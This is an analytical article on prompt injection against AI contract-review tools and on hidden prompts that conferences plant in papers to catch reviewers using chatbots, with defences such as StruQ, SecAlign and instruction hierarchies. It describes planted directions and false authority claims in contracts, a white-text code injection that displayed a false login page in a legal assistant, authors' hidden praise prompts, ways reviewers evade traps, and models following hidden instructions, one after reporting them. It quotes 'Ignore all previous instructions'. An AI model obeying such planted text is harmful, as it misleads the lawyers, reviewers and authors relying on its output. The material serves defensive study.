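Heimann, Taylor and Jacob work for Ivo AI, which sells contract review software. In November 2026 they published *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, the first test of prompt-injection guards on contracts. For the test, they wrote 14 short texts to add to contracts.

| Kind of text | Number | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised directions | 9 | Tell the reviewing system to give a false answer, give no answer, leave out a subject or rely on only one section |
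| False claims about authority or scope | 3 | State that lawyers have already approved the terms, or that the terms fall outside the review |
| Harmless controls | 2 | An ordinary clause about sending notices, and a request that AI systems include the contract's date in their answers |

Some of the directions were blunt commands like those in research papers. Others used formal legal language, and one imitated a drafting note that someone had forgotten to delete. A counterparty caught with such a note could claim it was an honest mistake.

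The false claims contain no instructions. They are hard to judge because lawyers do approve terms in advance, and parties do put some terms in separate documents. The contract alone may not show whether a claim is true.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of AI judges on other tasks, gives some reason to think such claims could work. A note stating that a problem existed swayed the judges far more than a request to check for one, and the effect was largest when the note was presented as coming from an expert. However, the judges gave more weight to their instructions than to lines in the material they were judging, and a counterparty normally controls only that material.

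The request about the contract's date tests whether a guard can avoid flagging a clause addressed to machines. A company may have good reasons to include one, so a guard that flags every mention of AI would cause trouble for honest counterparties.

### Why contracts set off alarms

Contracts are full of legitimate commands, including obligations that each party "shall" meet and clauses that override other clauses. A sentence telling the reader to disregard other text would look suspicious in an essay, but in a contract it may just settle which of two clauses applies.

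Length makes false alarms more likely. Most of the guards in the Ivo AI study process a contract in sections of 512 tokens and flag the whole document if any section looks suspicious. The median contract had 13 sections. If a guard wrongly flagged 1% of sections, and each error were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

of contracts of that length. For the longest contract, with 358 sections, the chance of a false alarm would be about 97%.

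Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences that varied an instruction's purpose separately from its wording, to find out what the guards were reacting to. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" raised the average score by 0.46 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the eight guards whose scores had room to rise. A standard legal opening, "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", raised the score of one guard, ProtectAI v2, almost as much.

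The purpose of the instruction mattered much less. Even Wolf Defender, the guard that did best on this test, flagged harmful instructions only 27.9 percentage points more often than harmless ones. A clause addressed to an AI reviewer should attract more suspicion, but seven of the eleven guards gave lower scores to instructions that named an AI system than to the same instructions addressed to "you". Some of these differences were tiny.

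### Eleven guards and a simple text search

The researchers measured false alarms on 683 private contracts from a review system in commercial use and 510 public ones from CUAD, a collection of contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They then inserted each of the nine unauthorised directions into 60 contracts from each set.

The first two columns of figures below show how many unaltered contracts each guard flagged at its default setting. The last two show how many attacks it found when the researchers adjusted the setting to allow false alarms on 1% of contracts. The researchers marked some results as unstable because too many contracts had almost identical scores.

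| Guard | Private contracts wrongly flagged | Public contracts wrongly flagged | Attacks found, private | Attacks found, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 38.0% | 31.5% |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 1.02% | 0.20% | 21.3% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | Unstable | 23.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller version | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
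| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.7% | 3.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0% | 2.0% |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | Unstable | Unstable |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100% | 1.7% | Unstable |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100% | Unstable | Unstable |

At their default settings, deepset and DistilBERT would send almost every contract to a lawyer for checking. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms, but only because it hardly ever flagged anything.

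The researchers also tried a text search for five patterns based on well-known attack phrases. It flagged 2 of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones, and it detected two of the nine directions (22.2%). No guard beat the search on every measure. Because the search catches only stock phrases, this result reflects the guards' weakness more than the search's strength.

Horizon Labs trained its guard specifically on attacks inside documents, and that guard found the most attacks in both sets. But it often reacted to added text regardless of its content. When the researchers compared each private contract with its altered version, the guard ranked the altered one higher about 90% of the time when the addition was an attack and 83% of the time when it was harmless.

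A detector's good score on one kind of document may not carry over to another. PIGuard had detected 94% of the direct orders in student answers, but at a 1% false alarm rate it found only 31.3% of the attacks in public contracts and 4.6% in private ones. Results also varied with the subject of the planted text. On the private contracts, ProtectAI v2 ranked altered contracts above the originals 37% of the time when the text concerned guaranteed service levels, and 77% of the time when it concerned confidentiality.

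One reason for the misses is that surrounding text can make an attack harder to detect. ProtectAI v1 recognised three of the four blunt commands when they were presented alone, but caught them only 2% of the time inside contracts it had not already flagged. Directions written in the style of a contract were hard to detect even in isolation. Of the seven guards that left most unaltered contracts unflagged, none recognised more than two of the five directions.

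For five of the eleven guards, the score for a public contract depended almost entirely on the contract and hardly on which text the researchers had added. Heimann and colleagues point out that a company with long or heavily formatted contracts could therefore get slower or worse service for reasons unrelated to risk.

### Using a language model as the guard

General-purpose language models did much better when asked to look for text planted to manipulate an automated reader. The researchers tested two Anthropic models, the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Opus separated every attacked contract from its original in both the private and public sets. Haiku did so for 98.2% of the private contracts and 96.9% of the public ones.

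Haiku's main weakness was flagging the harmless request about the contract's date, which it did in 80% of the private contracts. In the earlier test with isolated sentences, it had flagged no more than about 6% of the harmless ones, so testing only single sentences would have missed the problem.

The researchers then combined the models in a cascade, in which Haiku checks every contract and Opus checks only the passages Haiku flags. The cascade found 90% of the unauthorised directions in private contracts, the same as Haiku alone, and flagged neither the unaltered contracts nor the harmless request. It cost 0.02 cents more per contract than Haiku alone, while Opus alone cost about 6.5 times as much as the cascade. When asked to flag only what it was at least 95% sure about, Haiku alone cost slightly less than the cascade, but it found fewer attacks (84.4%) and still flagged the harmless request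 65% of the time.

False claims about authority or scope remained difficult to detect. The specialised guards had almost no ability to detect them. Both Claude models found some, but Opus found fewer than Haiku because it defined manipulation too narrowly. This limits the cascade, because Opus can dismiss a false claim that Haiku correctly flagged.

Opus's false alarm rate of zero probably rests on a small sample. According to the study, its rates cover every contract, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 or 510 gives Haiku's reported rates of 1.67% and 5.00%. Those rates match one and three contracts out of 60, the number used in the attack tests. If Opus was also tested for false alarms on only 60 contracts, zero false alarms is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%.

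Other limits apply to all the systems. Heimann and colleagues planted every attack themselves, used only English-language US commercial contracts, and left out text hidden by formatting. They measured whether a guard detected the planted text, not whether the text changed a review tool's answer, so their results can't show how many missed attacks would have done harm.

### Three real alarms out of 103

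A guard's usefulness also depends on how many contracts contain an attack. Nobody knows the real number, so suppose it is 10 in 10,000. Suppose also that a guard finds 31% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean contracts, roughly what the two best guards achieved on the public set.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked contracts | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Clean contracts | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |

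The share of alarms that point to a real attack is

(0.31 × 10) / (0.31 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 3%

If a lawyer spent 15 minutes on each alarm, the company would pay for about 26 hours of work to find three attacks, and it would still miss seven. A lawyer who has dismissed 30 false alarms in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it carefully.

If 100 of 10,000 contracts contained attacks, about the rate of hidden injections that Zhang and colleagues detected in résumés, the same guard would find 31 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Almost a quarter of its alarms would then be real, although its detection and false-alarm rates would be unchanged.

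The cascade would find about 9 of the 10 attacks in the original example if they resembled the study's unauthorised directions. Its number of false alarms is much less certain. Zero false alarms in 60 contracts could mean anywhere from none to almost 500 in 10,000. A company would have to run the cascade on a few thousand of its own contracts to find out.

### A false login page

Planted text can do more than change an answer. In *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*, the security company PromptArmor showed that a flaw in Vincent, vLex's AI legal research assistant, let an uploaded document display a false vLex login page over the lawyer's screen. A Jones Walker article on Mondaq dates the finding to December 2025.

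The researchers hid a fabricated witness quotation in white text at the bottom of a document. The quotation contained web page code. When a user asked Vincent to list the direct quotations, it repeated this one, and the user's browser ran the code as if it were part of Vincent's own page. Anyone who then typed in a password would have sent it to the attacker.

The lawyer had asked Vincent to repeat quotations, so the planted text didn't need to order it to ignore the lawyer. PromptArmor also found that code could run again whenever a user reopened a stored chat, and warned that an attacker might have used this to take over the user's session and read client data.

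vLex changed the product in line with PromptArmor's recommendations before PromptArmor published its account. The account describes a demonstration and names no real victims. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI suppliers, so it benefits from publicising such flaws, but vLex's fix supports its claim that the problem was real.

PromptArmor also advises users to restrict access to collections with untrusted documents and not to upload files from unverified sources on the internet. The second recommendation is hard to follow with contracts, because a buyer can't review a supplier's draft without opening it. If a tool displays the model's answer as plain text, planted code can't run even if the model repeats it.

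### Misleading terms in plain view

A counterparty can mislead a reviewer without making a false statement or including text addressed to the software. Suppose a supplier accepts liability for all "Losses", but a definition 30 pages earlier limits that word to the cost of replacing a faulty part. A tool that receives only the liability clause will probably report that the customer has generous protection.

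Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, tested a similar problem with ordinary contracts. In one contract, a clause defined "Trademarks" as only the names on an attached list, and a separate clause required a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor had to report a confusingly similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

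Many review tools send the model only the passages that seem most relevant to a question. In Wu and Xiao's tests, those passages included the necessary definition 29% to 44% of the time. If the software leaves out the definition, a counterparty can get a misleading term through the review without having to trick the model.

Supplying the definition helped less than the trademark example suggests. GPT-5.6-terra answered 1,500 questions about CUAD contracts, and its accuracy rose from 78.7% without the definitions to 84.0% with them. The definitions corrected 163 of its 320 errors but also made 83 correct answers wrong. Some definitions referred to other parts of the contract, such as a list removed from the public copy.

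The model could usually apply a new meaning when the prompt stated it directly. In a separate test with 1,244 redefined words, GPT-5.6-terra followed the new meaning 95.0% of the time and GPT-6-astra 99.8%. In a real contract, a model must also find the definition, follow its references and decide what it means for the case at hand.

Asking a model the same question several times is a poor way for a buyer to check its answer, because the model may repeat the same error. On questions about invented company vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 229 wrong first answers and repeated 93 of them in all ten further attempts.

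The exact error rates are uncertain because language models drafted most of the answer keys. When two other models checked a sample of 20 contract questions, both agreed with the key on only 13. The sample of 1,500 also had a disproportionate number of hard questions. Wu and Xiao estimate an error rate of 13.2% without definitions across their full set of 6,529.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) came closer to deceptive drafting by using a language model to plant flaws in more than 7,500 contracts. The flaws included contradictions, missing terms and words used inconsistently with their definitions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best of four models at detecting whether a contract contained a flaw, and it caught about 90% or more of the flawed CUAD contracts.

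Only about 49% of the contracts the model flagged contained a planted flaw, and its overall accuracy was about 48%. These figures imply that roughly half of the contracts in the test were flawed, so a program that flagged every contract would have done about as well. The models tested are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The four models also struggled to explain the flaws. When a planted flaw broke a law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. Other AI systems rated the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. A lawyer reading such a clear explanation could easily miss that it is incomplete.

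Missing terms can be especially expensive because there is no suspicious sentence to highlight. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite a US construction dispute in which the lack of a clause excluding indirect losses led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than 20 times the contractor's fee. A tool can catch such an omission only if someone has told it which clauses to expect.

### Reassuring language

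A counterparty might also influence a model by describing a clause as normal or fair. The law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec argues in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* that references to "generally accepted practice" or an irrelevant legal authority could make a tool less critical. Human lawyers tend to skip such phrases because every drafter uses them. The firm concedes that nobody has yet tested this effect on AI tools in a controlled experiment with contracts.

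The evidence it cites comes from related tasks. In one experiment, Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues added a fake reference to the worse of two answers. The reference reversed GPT-4's preference in only 4% to 9% of cases when the answers clearly differed in quality, but in 40% when they were close. GPT-4 is now an old model, but if the pattern holds for contracts, reassuring language would matter most for borderline clauses, such as a liability cap that is slightly too low.

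A newer study by Apurv Verma tested 14 model configurations on legal citations. They caught at least 93% of citations to nonexistent cases, but only 37% to 61% of citations in court opinions that named a real case and gave the wrong page. A supplier could therefore cite a real authority that doesn't support the clause, and a tool that only checks whether the source exists would accept it.

### No known attack on a real negotiation

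No public report appears to document a party using planted text to manipulate an AI review during a real contract negotiation. Heimann and colleagues say there are few documented attacks on AI contract review, so they planted their own. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* warns that a party could put instructions in a document it sends to a counterparty, but presents this as a possibility.

The known legal cases involve court filings, but Smith (2026), in *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection*, thinks the opposing solicitor is more likely than a judge to put a third party's document through AI software. The same applies to contracts, where the recipient's lawyers have to examine the other side's draft.

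The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Researchers found hidden prompts in preprints by searching a public archive, but companies usually keep contract drafts confidential. A buyer who discovers a planted clause can also tell only the supplier and ask them to remove it.

The contracts in the Ivo AI study don't settle the question either. CUAD dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, so its contracts are unlikely to contain instructions for chatbots. Some of the private contracts are recent enough to contain them, and the five-pattern search flagged two, but Heimann and colleagues counted both as false alarms.

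## Hidden prompts that evaluators set to catch AI use

Conference organisers use hidden prompts too, to find out which reviewers rely on AI. Before sending a paper to its reviewers, they add an instruction that tells a language model to include certain words, known as a trap phrase, in its review. A reviewer who uploads the file to a chatbot and copies the answer may hand in a review containing the phrase, which the organisers can find with a text search. Some authors had defended their own hidden prompts as traps, but they had written those prompts to get praise, whereas organisers only want a harmless marker in the review.

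### The trap at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) put hidden prompts in all the papers submitted for its 2026 meeting to catch AI use in reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) is the organisers' own account.

ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned them, except those built into ordinary tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish a finished review, but not to summarise the paper, judge it or draft the review. Authors could require Policy A for their own papers. Only reviewers who had chosen Policy A or said they would accept either policy worked under Policy A, so everyone who could be penalised through the hidden prompts had agreed not to use a model.

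For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction to use both. They searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match, partly to make sure the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden prompt. They did not use software that judges whether a text sounds AI-written.

The search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers working under Policy A, and ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 people from its reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of them contained the phrases. Some reviewers were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who review other people's work in return for having their own considered. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role for papers still under review, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers.

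Published accounts differ on how many submissions ICML received. Agarwal and colleagues put the 497 papers at about 2% of the total, which suggests roughly 25,000 submissions. Ben Recht (2026), in *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, writes that there were more than 33,000, which would make the share 1.5%. A rounded 2% fits any total from about 20,000 to 33,000, so Recht's figure is only just compatible with the organisers' account. He gives no source for it, and it may include papers that authors registered but never completed, so about 25,000 is the better estimate.

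The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews written under Policy B, so 1% is not the share of Policy A reviewers who broke the rule. The figure is also compatible with Pangram's estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, because Pangram checked for AI-written text from any reviewer, while ICML acted only against people who had promised not to use AI and whose reviews contained the phrases.

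Limiting the penalties to Policy A also avoided the difficulty of deciding whether Policy B reviewers had broken the rules. A Policy B reviewer could upload a paper to understand it, then ask the same chatbot to polish their own review. The chatbot might then add the trap phrases even though the reviewer had done nothing wrong. The phrases suggest that a model processed the paper, but they don't show what the reviewer asked it to do.

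### The chance of accusing an honest reviewer

Suppose an organiser uses the same trap phrase in every paper, and one honest review in 10,000 happens to contain it. The risk to any one reviewer is tiny. ICML had roughly 80,000 reviews, though, if 795 was about 1% of them. The chance of at least one false match among that many would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^80,000 ≈ 99.97%

and the organiser should expect about eight. The one in 10,000 is also only an average. A reviewer who likes the phrase and uses it in every review would match every time.

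Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method on which ICML based its trap. They avoid the problem by choosing a phrase at random for each paper. A reviewer may have a favourite opening sentence, but it will match only if the random draw happens to have picked that sentence for that paper. An organiser can then calculate the risk without knowing how people usually write:

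expected false matches = number of reviews × average number of listed phrases per review / number of phrases on the list

Rao and colleagues compared three kinds of phrase: a five-word opening built from short lists of ordinary words, such as "paper" or "study"; a rare technical term taken from conference papers; and an invented citation combining a common American surname with a year between 2014 and 2024. To see how often such phrases occur anyway, they searched 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, where nobody had planted them. The last column applies the formula to their counts.

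| Trap phrase | Phrases on the list | Average number in each review | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.28 |
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 4.735 | 133 |
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 0.025 | 0.006 |

The technical terms are a poor test for AI use because almost every review contains several of them. An organiser who checked for the opening words would wrongly accuse at least one reviewer at roughly one conference in four, compared with about one in 160 for invented citations.

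Two phrases per paper reduce the risk much further. A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.5 billion possible pairs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of 80,000 honest reviews contains seven phrases from the list. If one phrase were enough for a match, the organisers should expect about three false matches (80,000 × 7 / 170,000). Seven phrases make 21 pairs, so if a match requires both phrases, the expected number is

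80,000 × 21 / 14.5 billion ≈ 0.0001

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the actual probability of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review was also one in 10,000.

An organiser with a shorter list can still limit the risk, but may have to leave some reviews and phrases out of the check. Rao and colleagues first count how often any listed phrase appears in any review, without looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. If the count is too high for the chosen level of risk, their software sets aside reviews and phrases until it is low enough. The software looks for matches only after this step. For a 1% risk of any false accusation, the limit is about 1,100 appearances for the list of citations and 12 for the list of openings. The ICLR 2024 reviews had about 700 appearances of listed citations and more than 300 of listed openings.

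Rao and colleagues mixed 100 AI-written reviews containing trap phrases into the 28,028 real ones. At the 1% level, the software found all 100 when the phrases were invented citations, four when they were opening words, and none when they were technical terms. It flagged no real review in any of these tests. Dividing the 1% equally among all the reviews, which is the more familiar remedy, would not have worked because each review would have needed a false-match risk below one in 2.8 million, and none of the three lists is long enough to provide that.

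These calculations hold only if honest reviewers never see the hidden prompt. A reviewer who finds it and quotes it in a review will always match, however long the list is, so ICML still needed people to check the matches.

### Who slips through

A hidden prompt reveals AI use only if the model follows it. Rao and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and found that white text asking for an invented citation succeeded 98.6% of the time on average. ICML's organisers ran their own tests shortly before the 2026 submission deadline and found success rates above 80% for most leading models, so some careless reviewers probably went undetected because their model didn't follow the prompt.

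A reviewer who rewords an AI-written review may still be caught. When Rao and colleagues had a second model paraphrase the AI-written reviews, the invented citation survived in 94% to 100% of them, depending on the model, though the opening words never did. Asking the chatbot whether a paper contained a hidden instruction was also unreliable. GPT-4o detected the instruction in at most 19% of papers, and it sometimes reported the instruction and then followed it anyway.

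A reviewer who knows about the trap can avoid it by deleting the planted phrases from the review, copying the paper's visible text into a clean file, or giving the chatbot pictures of the pages. Cutting off the last page also removes an instruction placed there. Rao and colleagues found that instructions worked much less often in the middle of the paper, where two versions succeeded in only 46% and 21% of papers.

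They also tried a line of small French text, in case a chatbot reads pages as images and misses white letters. It produced the invented citation at least 92% of the time, but a reviewer can see the line and, if they read French, understand it.

A trap also misses anyone who asks a chatbot for its opinion and writes the review in their own words, even if the AI made the whole judgment. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their method may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". The method was publicly known for almost the entire review period, so the 795 reviews are a minimum.

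### A paper rejected by mistake

The NeurIPS organisers set a similar trap for their December 2026 meeting. Reviewers may use chatbots for background research, but NeurIPS bans them from uploading papers to chatbots because the papers are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes what happened when reviewers found the prompts.

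Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight papers to review. He sometimes converts PDFs into Word documents, which made some of the hidden text visible. He assumed that the first paper's authors had planted it to get a good review, and he rejected the paper. He changed his mind after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit.

Auer fears that other reviewers made the same mistake and never discovered it. The organisers told The Transmitter that they had replied to every reviewer who noticed the prompts and asked them not to penalise the papers. That doesn't help if a reviewer gives a low score without saying why. By 2026, reviewers had good reason to be suspicious, since authors had hidden prompts in papers and conferences had threatened to punish them. Organisers could warn reviewers that any hidden text might come from the conference,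 but this would also tell dishonest reviewers what to look for. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss details because doing so would make the trap less effective.

The Transmitter gives "The claims of the paper" as an example of a NeurIPS trap phrase, which honest reviewers could easily write. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the organisers' version of her own paper. If the phrases were identical in all five, NeurIPS lost the protection that random selection gives honest reviewers, and their risk of being wrongly flagged depends on how common the phrases are. That risk could still be very low if the organisers combined several phrases at random and required a review to contain all of them.

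### Whether organisers should set traps at all

Auer objects to traps mainly because of trust. He argues that they treat reviewers as suspects, when reviewing depends on goodwill. He also thinks conferences should discuss how to use AI instead of prohibiting it. That argument is stronger against NeurIPS, whose reviewers all worked under the same ban, than against ICML, which gave its reviewers a choice. Agarwal and colleagues also appeal to trust, but they mean trust between people who have agreed to a rule.

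Atito calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" because they don't address the larger problems of peer review. She thinks reviewers get too much of the blame because their failure is the one everyone can see.

Recht calls ICML's whole process a farce. He argues that the conference already accepts papers almost at random, and that each new rule makes reviewing more mechanical and so better suited to a machine. He also points out that only 74 of 500 people answered the survey behind the two policies. The low response is a fair reason to doubt that the policies reflect what most researchers want, but it doesn't excuse a reviewer who agreed to one of them and then broke it.

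Recht also overstates the punishment. According to the organisers, ICML rejected only the 497 papers for which a flagged person was the reciprocal reviewer. Recht writes that it rejected every paper with a flagged reviewer among its authors, and in one place he gives the number as 800. He also predicts that people will check for hidden text before using a chatbot next year, which is harder to dispute because the organisers say the trap is easy to get around.

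Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replies that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that they identified hundreds of rule-breakers. He told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without any effort. Shah helped invent the method, ran it at ICML and shared it with NeurIPS, so he isn't a neutral judge of its reception. But the results support his claim that it works, because ICML's false-match risk was too low for chance to explain 795 matches.

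### Refusals, lookalike letters and links

A hidden prompt can do more than plant a phrase. Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin tested both manipulative and defensive prompts in a study that the journal Scientometrics published in July 2026. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports that they hid prompts at three positions in 100 real papers and gave the papers to ChatGPT and Gemini. Some prompts pushed the review towards a positive or negative verdict. The defensive ones worked in three ways:

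- A refusal prompt makes the chatbot decline to review the paper.
- A watermark prompt makes it replace some letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same.
- A link prompt makes it send the reviewer to a web page, which notifies the organisers when someone opens it.

Hidden prompts for a positive review, a refusal or a link each succeeded more than 98% of the time with both ChatGPT and Gemini. The watermark succeeded in 94% of attempts with ChatGPT and 88% with Gemini. Hidden prompts therefore work about equally well for authors seeking favourable reviews and organisers trying to detect AI use, and neither group could use them on a model that had learned to ignore hidden instructions.

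The study covered 42,000 outputs. Testing five types of prompt in three positions, with five repetitions, on 100 papers and two chatbots would give only 15,000, so some types probably included several wordings. Fourteen wordings in all would give exactly 42,000. An earlier version, *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026), reported 5,600 experiments and lower success rates, 78% for ChatGPT and 86% for Gemini. It also found that prompts near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later ones.

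The three defences aren't equally useful, despite their high success rates in the laboratory. A refusal by the AI stops a careless reviewer without accusing anyone, but it also reveals the trap, and the reviewer can try again with a clean copy. Cyrillic letters survive copying and pasting but disappear if the reviewer retypes the text. The link works only if the reviewer clicks on it, and an honest reviewer who discovers the hidden text might click out of curiosity.

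The paper *ChatGPT*, from December 2025, proposes that editors who want to set a trap first check the submission for text hidden by its author. A detector compares the stored text with the visible page and screens it for instructions. The editor adds the trap only if the submission passes, because adding it first would set off the detector every time. The detector correctly classified all ten manipulated and ten clean papers in the researchers' test, but this sample is too small to establish a false positive rate. The researchers report no test of the trap itself.

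### Traps in school and university assignments

Teachers can set the same kind of trap for students. A teacher might add a line in white type to an essay question, asking for a reference to a book unrelated to the course. A student who copies the whole question into a chatbot also copies the hidden line, and may hand in an essay that mentions the book. The trap usually won't catch students who retype the question or read the essay before submitting it.

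Teachers rarely have the statistical protection that ICML had, because a whole class normally gets the same question and therefore the same trap phrase. If the phrase is a plausible term from the subject that one honest student in 200 would use, the chance of at least one false match is about 14% in a class of 30 (1 − 0.995³⁰) and 53% across five classes of that size. An irrelevant phrase is less likely to produce false matches, but a cheating student can notice and delete it more easily.

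Hidden prompts pose the greatest danger to students who use screen readers. A screen reader works from a document's stored text and usually reads white text aloud like any other. A blind student may therefore hear the hidden line in the middle of the question, with nothing to show that other students can't see it. A student who follows the instruction will include the trap phrase in an honest essay. Students with dyslexia who have documents read aloud face the same risk, and a high-contrast display can make white text visible to someone with poor eyesight. Conference reviewers who are blind could also be affected.

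A longer or more random list of phrases can't prevent this, because the student received the instruction directly. The teacher would have to ask how the phrase got into the essay before accusing anyone, and the student might then have to disclose a disability to prove they hadn't cheated.

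## Building an assessment system that is harder to manipulate

Conferences set traps because some reviewers use AI against the rules. When an evaluator uses an AI grader openly, the risk is instead that submitters may try to change its scores. The evaluator can reduce this risk by comparing the page with its text layer, screening documents with a guard and adding warnings to the grading prompt, but some planted text will still reach the grader. The effect of that text depends on how the developer trained the model and how the evaluator designed the rest of the system.

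### Training a model to ignore instructions in documents

Ordinary training teaches a language model to follow instructions wherever they appear in the prompt. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to follow only instructions from the organisation running the system. Their software puts these instructions and the document in separate parts of the prompt, with reserved markers between them. It deletes any copy of these markers from the document so that a submitter can't fake the boundary. The researchers trained the model on examples in which the document contained an extra instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

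In tests on two open model families, Llama and Mistral, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. But an attack that used Llama's internal calculations to find an effective string of characters still succeeded 58% of the time, down from 97%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, suggest that StruQ remained vulnerable because its training only rewarded the right answer. It minimised

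−log P(right answer | prompt with planted instruction)

which falls as the right answer becomes more probable. SecAlign also shows the model the wrong answer, the one that obeys the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the right one. Handwritten attacks then never succeeded, and optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. The simulated attackers had full access to the model, which an author or student normally doesn't have.

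SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one that follows the system owner's request over the one that follows planted text. This is harder to do for scoring. In one SecAlign example, the owner asks for a computer program and the planted text asks whether dinosaurs exist, so it's obvious which request an answer follows. A grader returns a number in either case, and a 9 could come from a planted instruction or an excellent essay. To train a grader with such pairs, a developer would need to know what score each document deserves.

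Some manipulations, such as the fabricated grading examples that Li and colleagues tested at Michigan State University, contain no instructions, so the model has none to ignore. The researchers mainly tested defences that require no retraining, so their results don't show whether a specially trained grader would do better.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Developers have extended the separation of instructions and data into a ranking called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which has four ranks, from highest to lowest: system, developer, user and tool. Text from web pages and other outside sources belongs to the tool rank.

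The model starts with the set of all possible answers, B₀, and applies the constraints of each rank, Cᵢ, from the top down:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. Taken literally, this rule lets the model obey a request for a 10 planted in the document if the evaluator has asked only for a score from 1 to 10. The evaluator therefore also has to say that the score must depend on the rubric alone.

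The ranking of messages helps only if the software uses it. An evaluator can put the rubric in the developer's message and the document in a lower-ranked message, but a reviewer who pastes both into a single chat message gives them the same rank.

OpenAI used this ranking to retrain GPT-5-mini, one of the models that Li and colleagues had manipulated as a grader. During training, another model wrote a conflicting instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-mini and revised it after seeing the result. Average resistance across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The retrained model scored slightly lower on a measure of user preference.

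Guo and colleagues used only training tasks that a short program could check, such as including a required word or returning an answer in a fixed format. A program can't check whether an essay deserves a 6, and the task types they list don't include grading documents. The retrained model also improved on tests unlike its training tasks, so its resistance may carry over to grading, but the reported gains don't measure that.

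### What developers' injection tests cover

In the developers' own tests, recent models resist planted instructions much better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in an internal test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from about 3.8% to 0.2%.

OpenAI and Anthropic also report results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Its benchmark estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. This chance fell from 27.0% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% with Astra. It fell from 5.5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The two companies may not have used the same set of attacks, so these figures don't show whose model is safer. Anthropic's *System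 Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

These tests mostly concern models that act on a user's behalf. In OpenAI's Gray Swan test, attackers tried to make the model steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments while it wrote code, used software tools or operated a computer. The system card describes no test in which a document was designed to raise its own score. A model that resists the tested attacks could still be manipulated into giving an essay a higher mark than it deserves.

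The same model can be much easier to attack in one task than in another. VentureBeat reports that attackers succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and far more often when it used a web browser. There is no reason to expect either rate to apply to essay grading.

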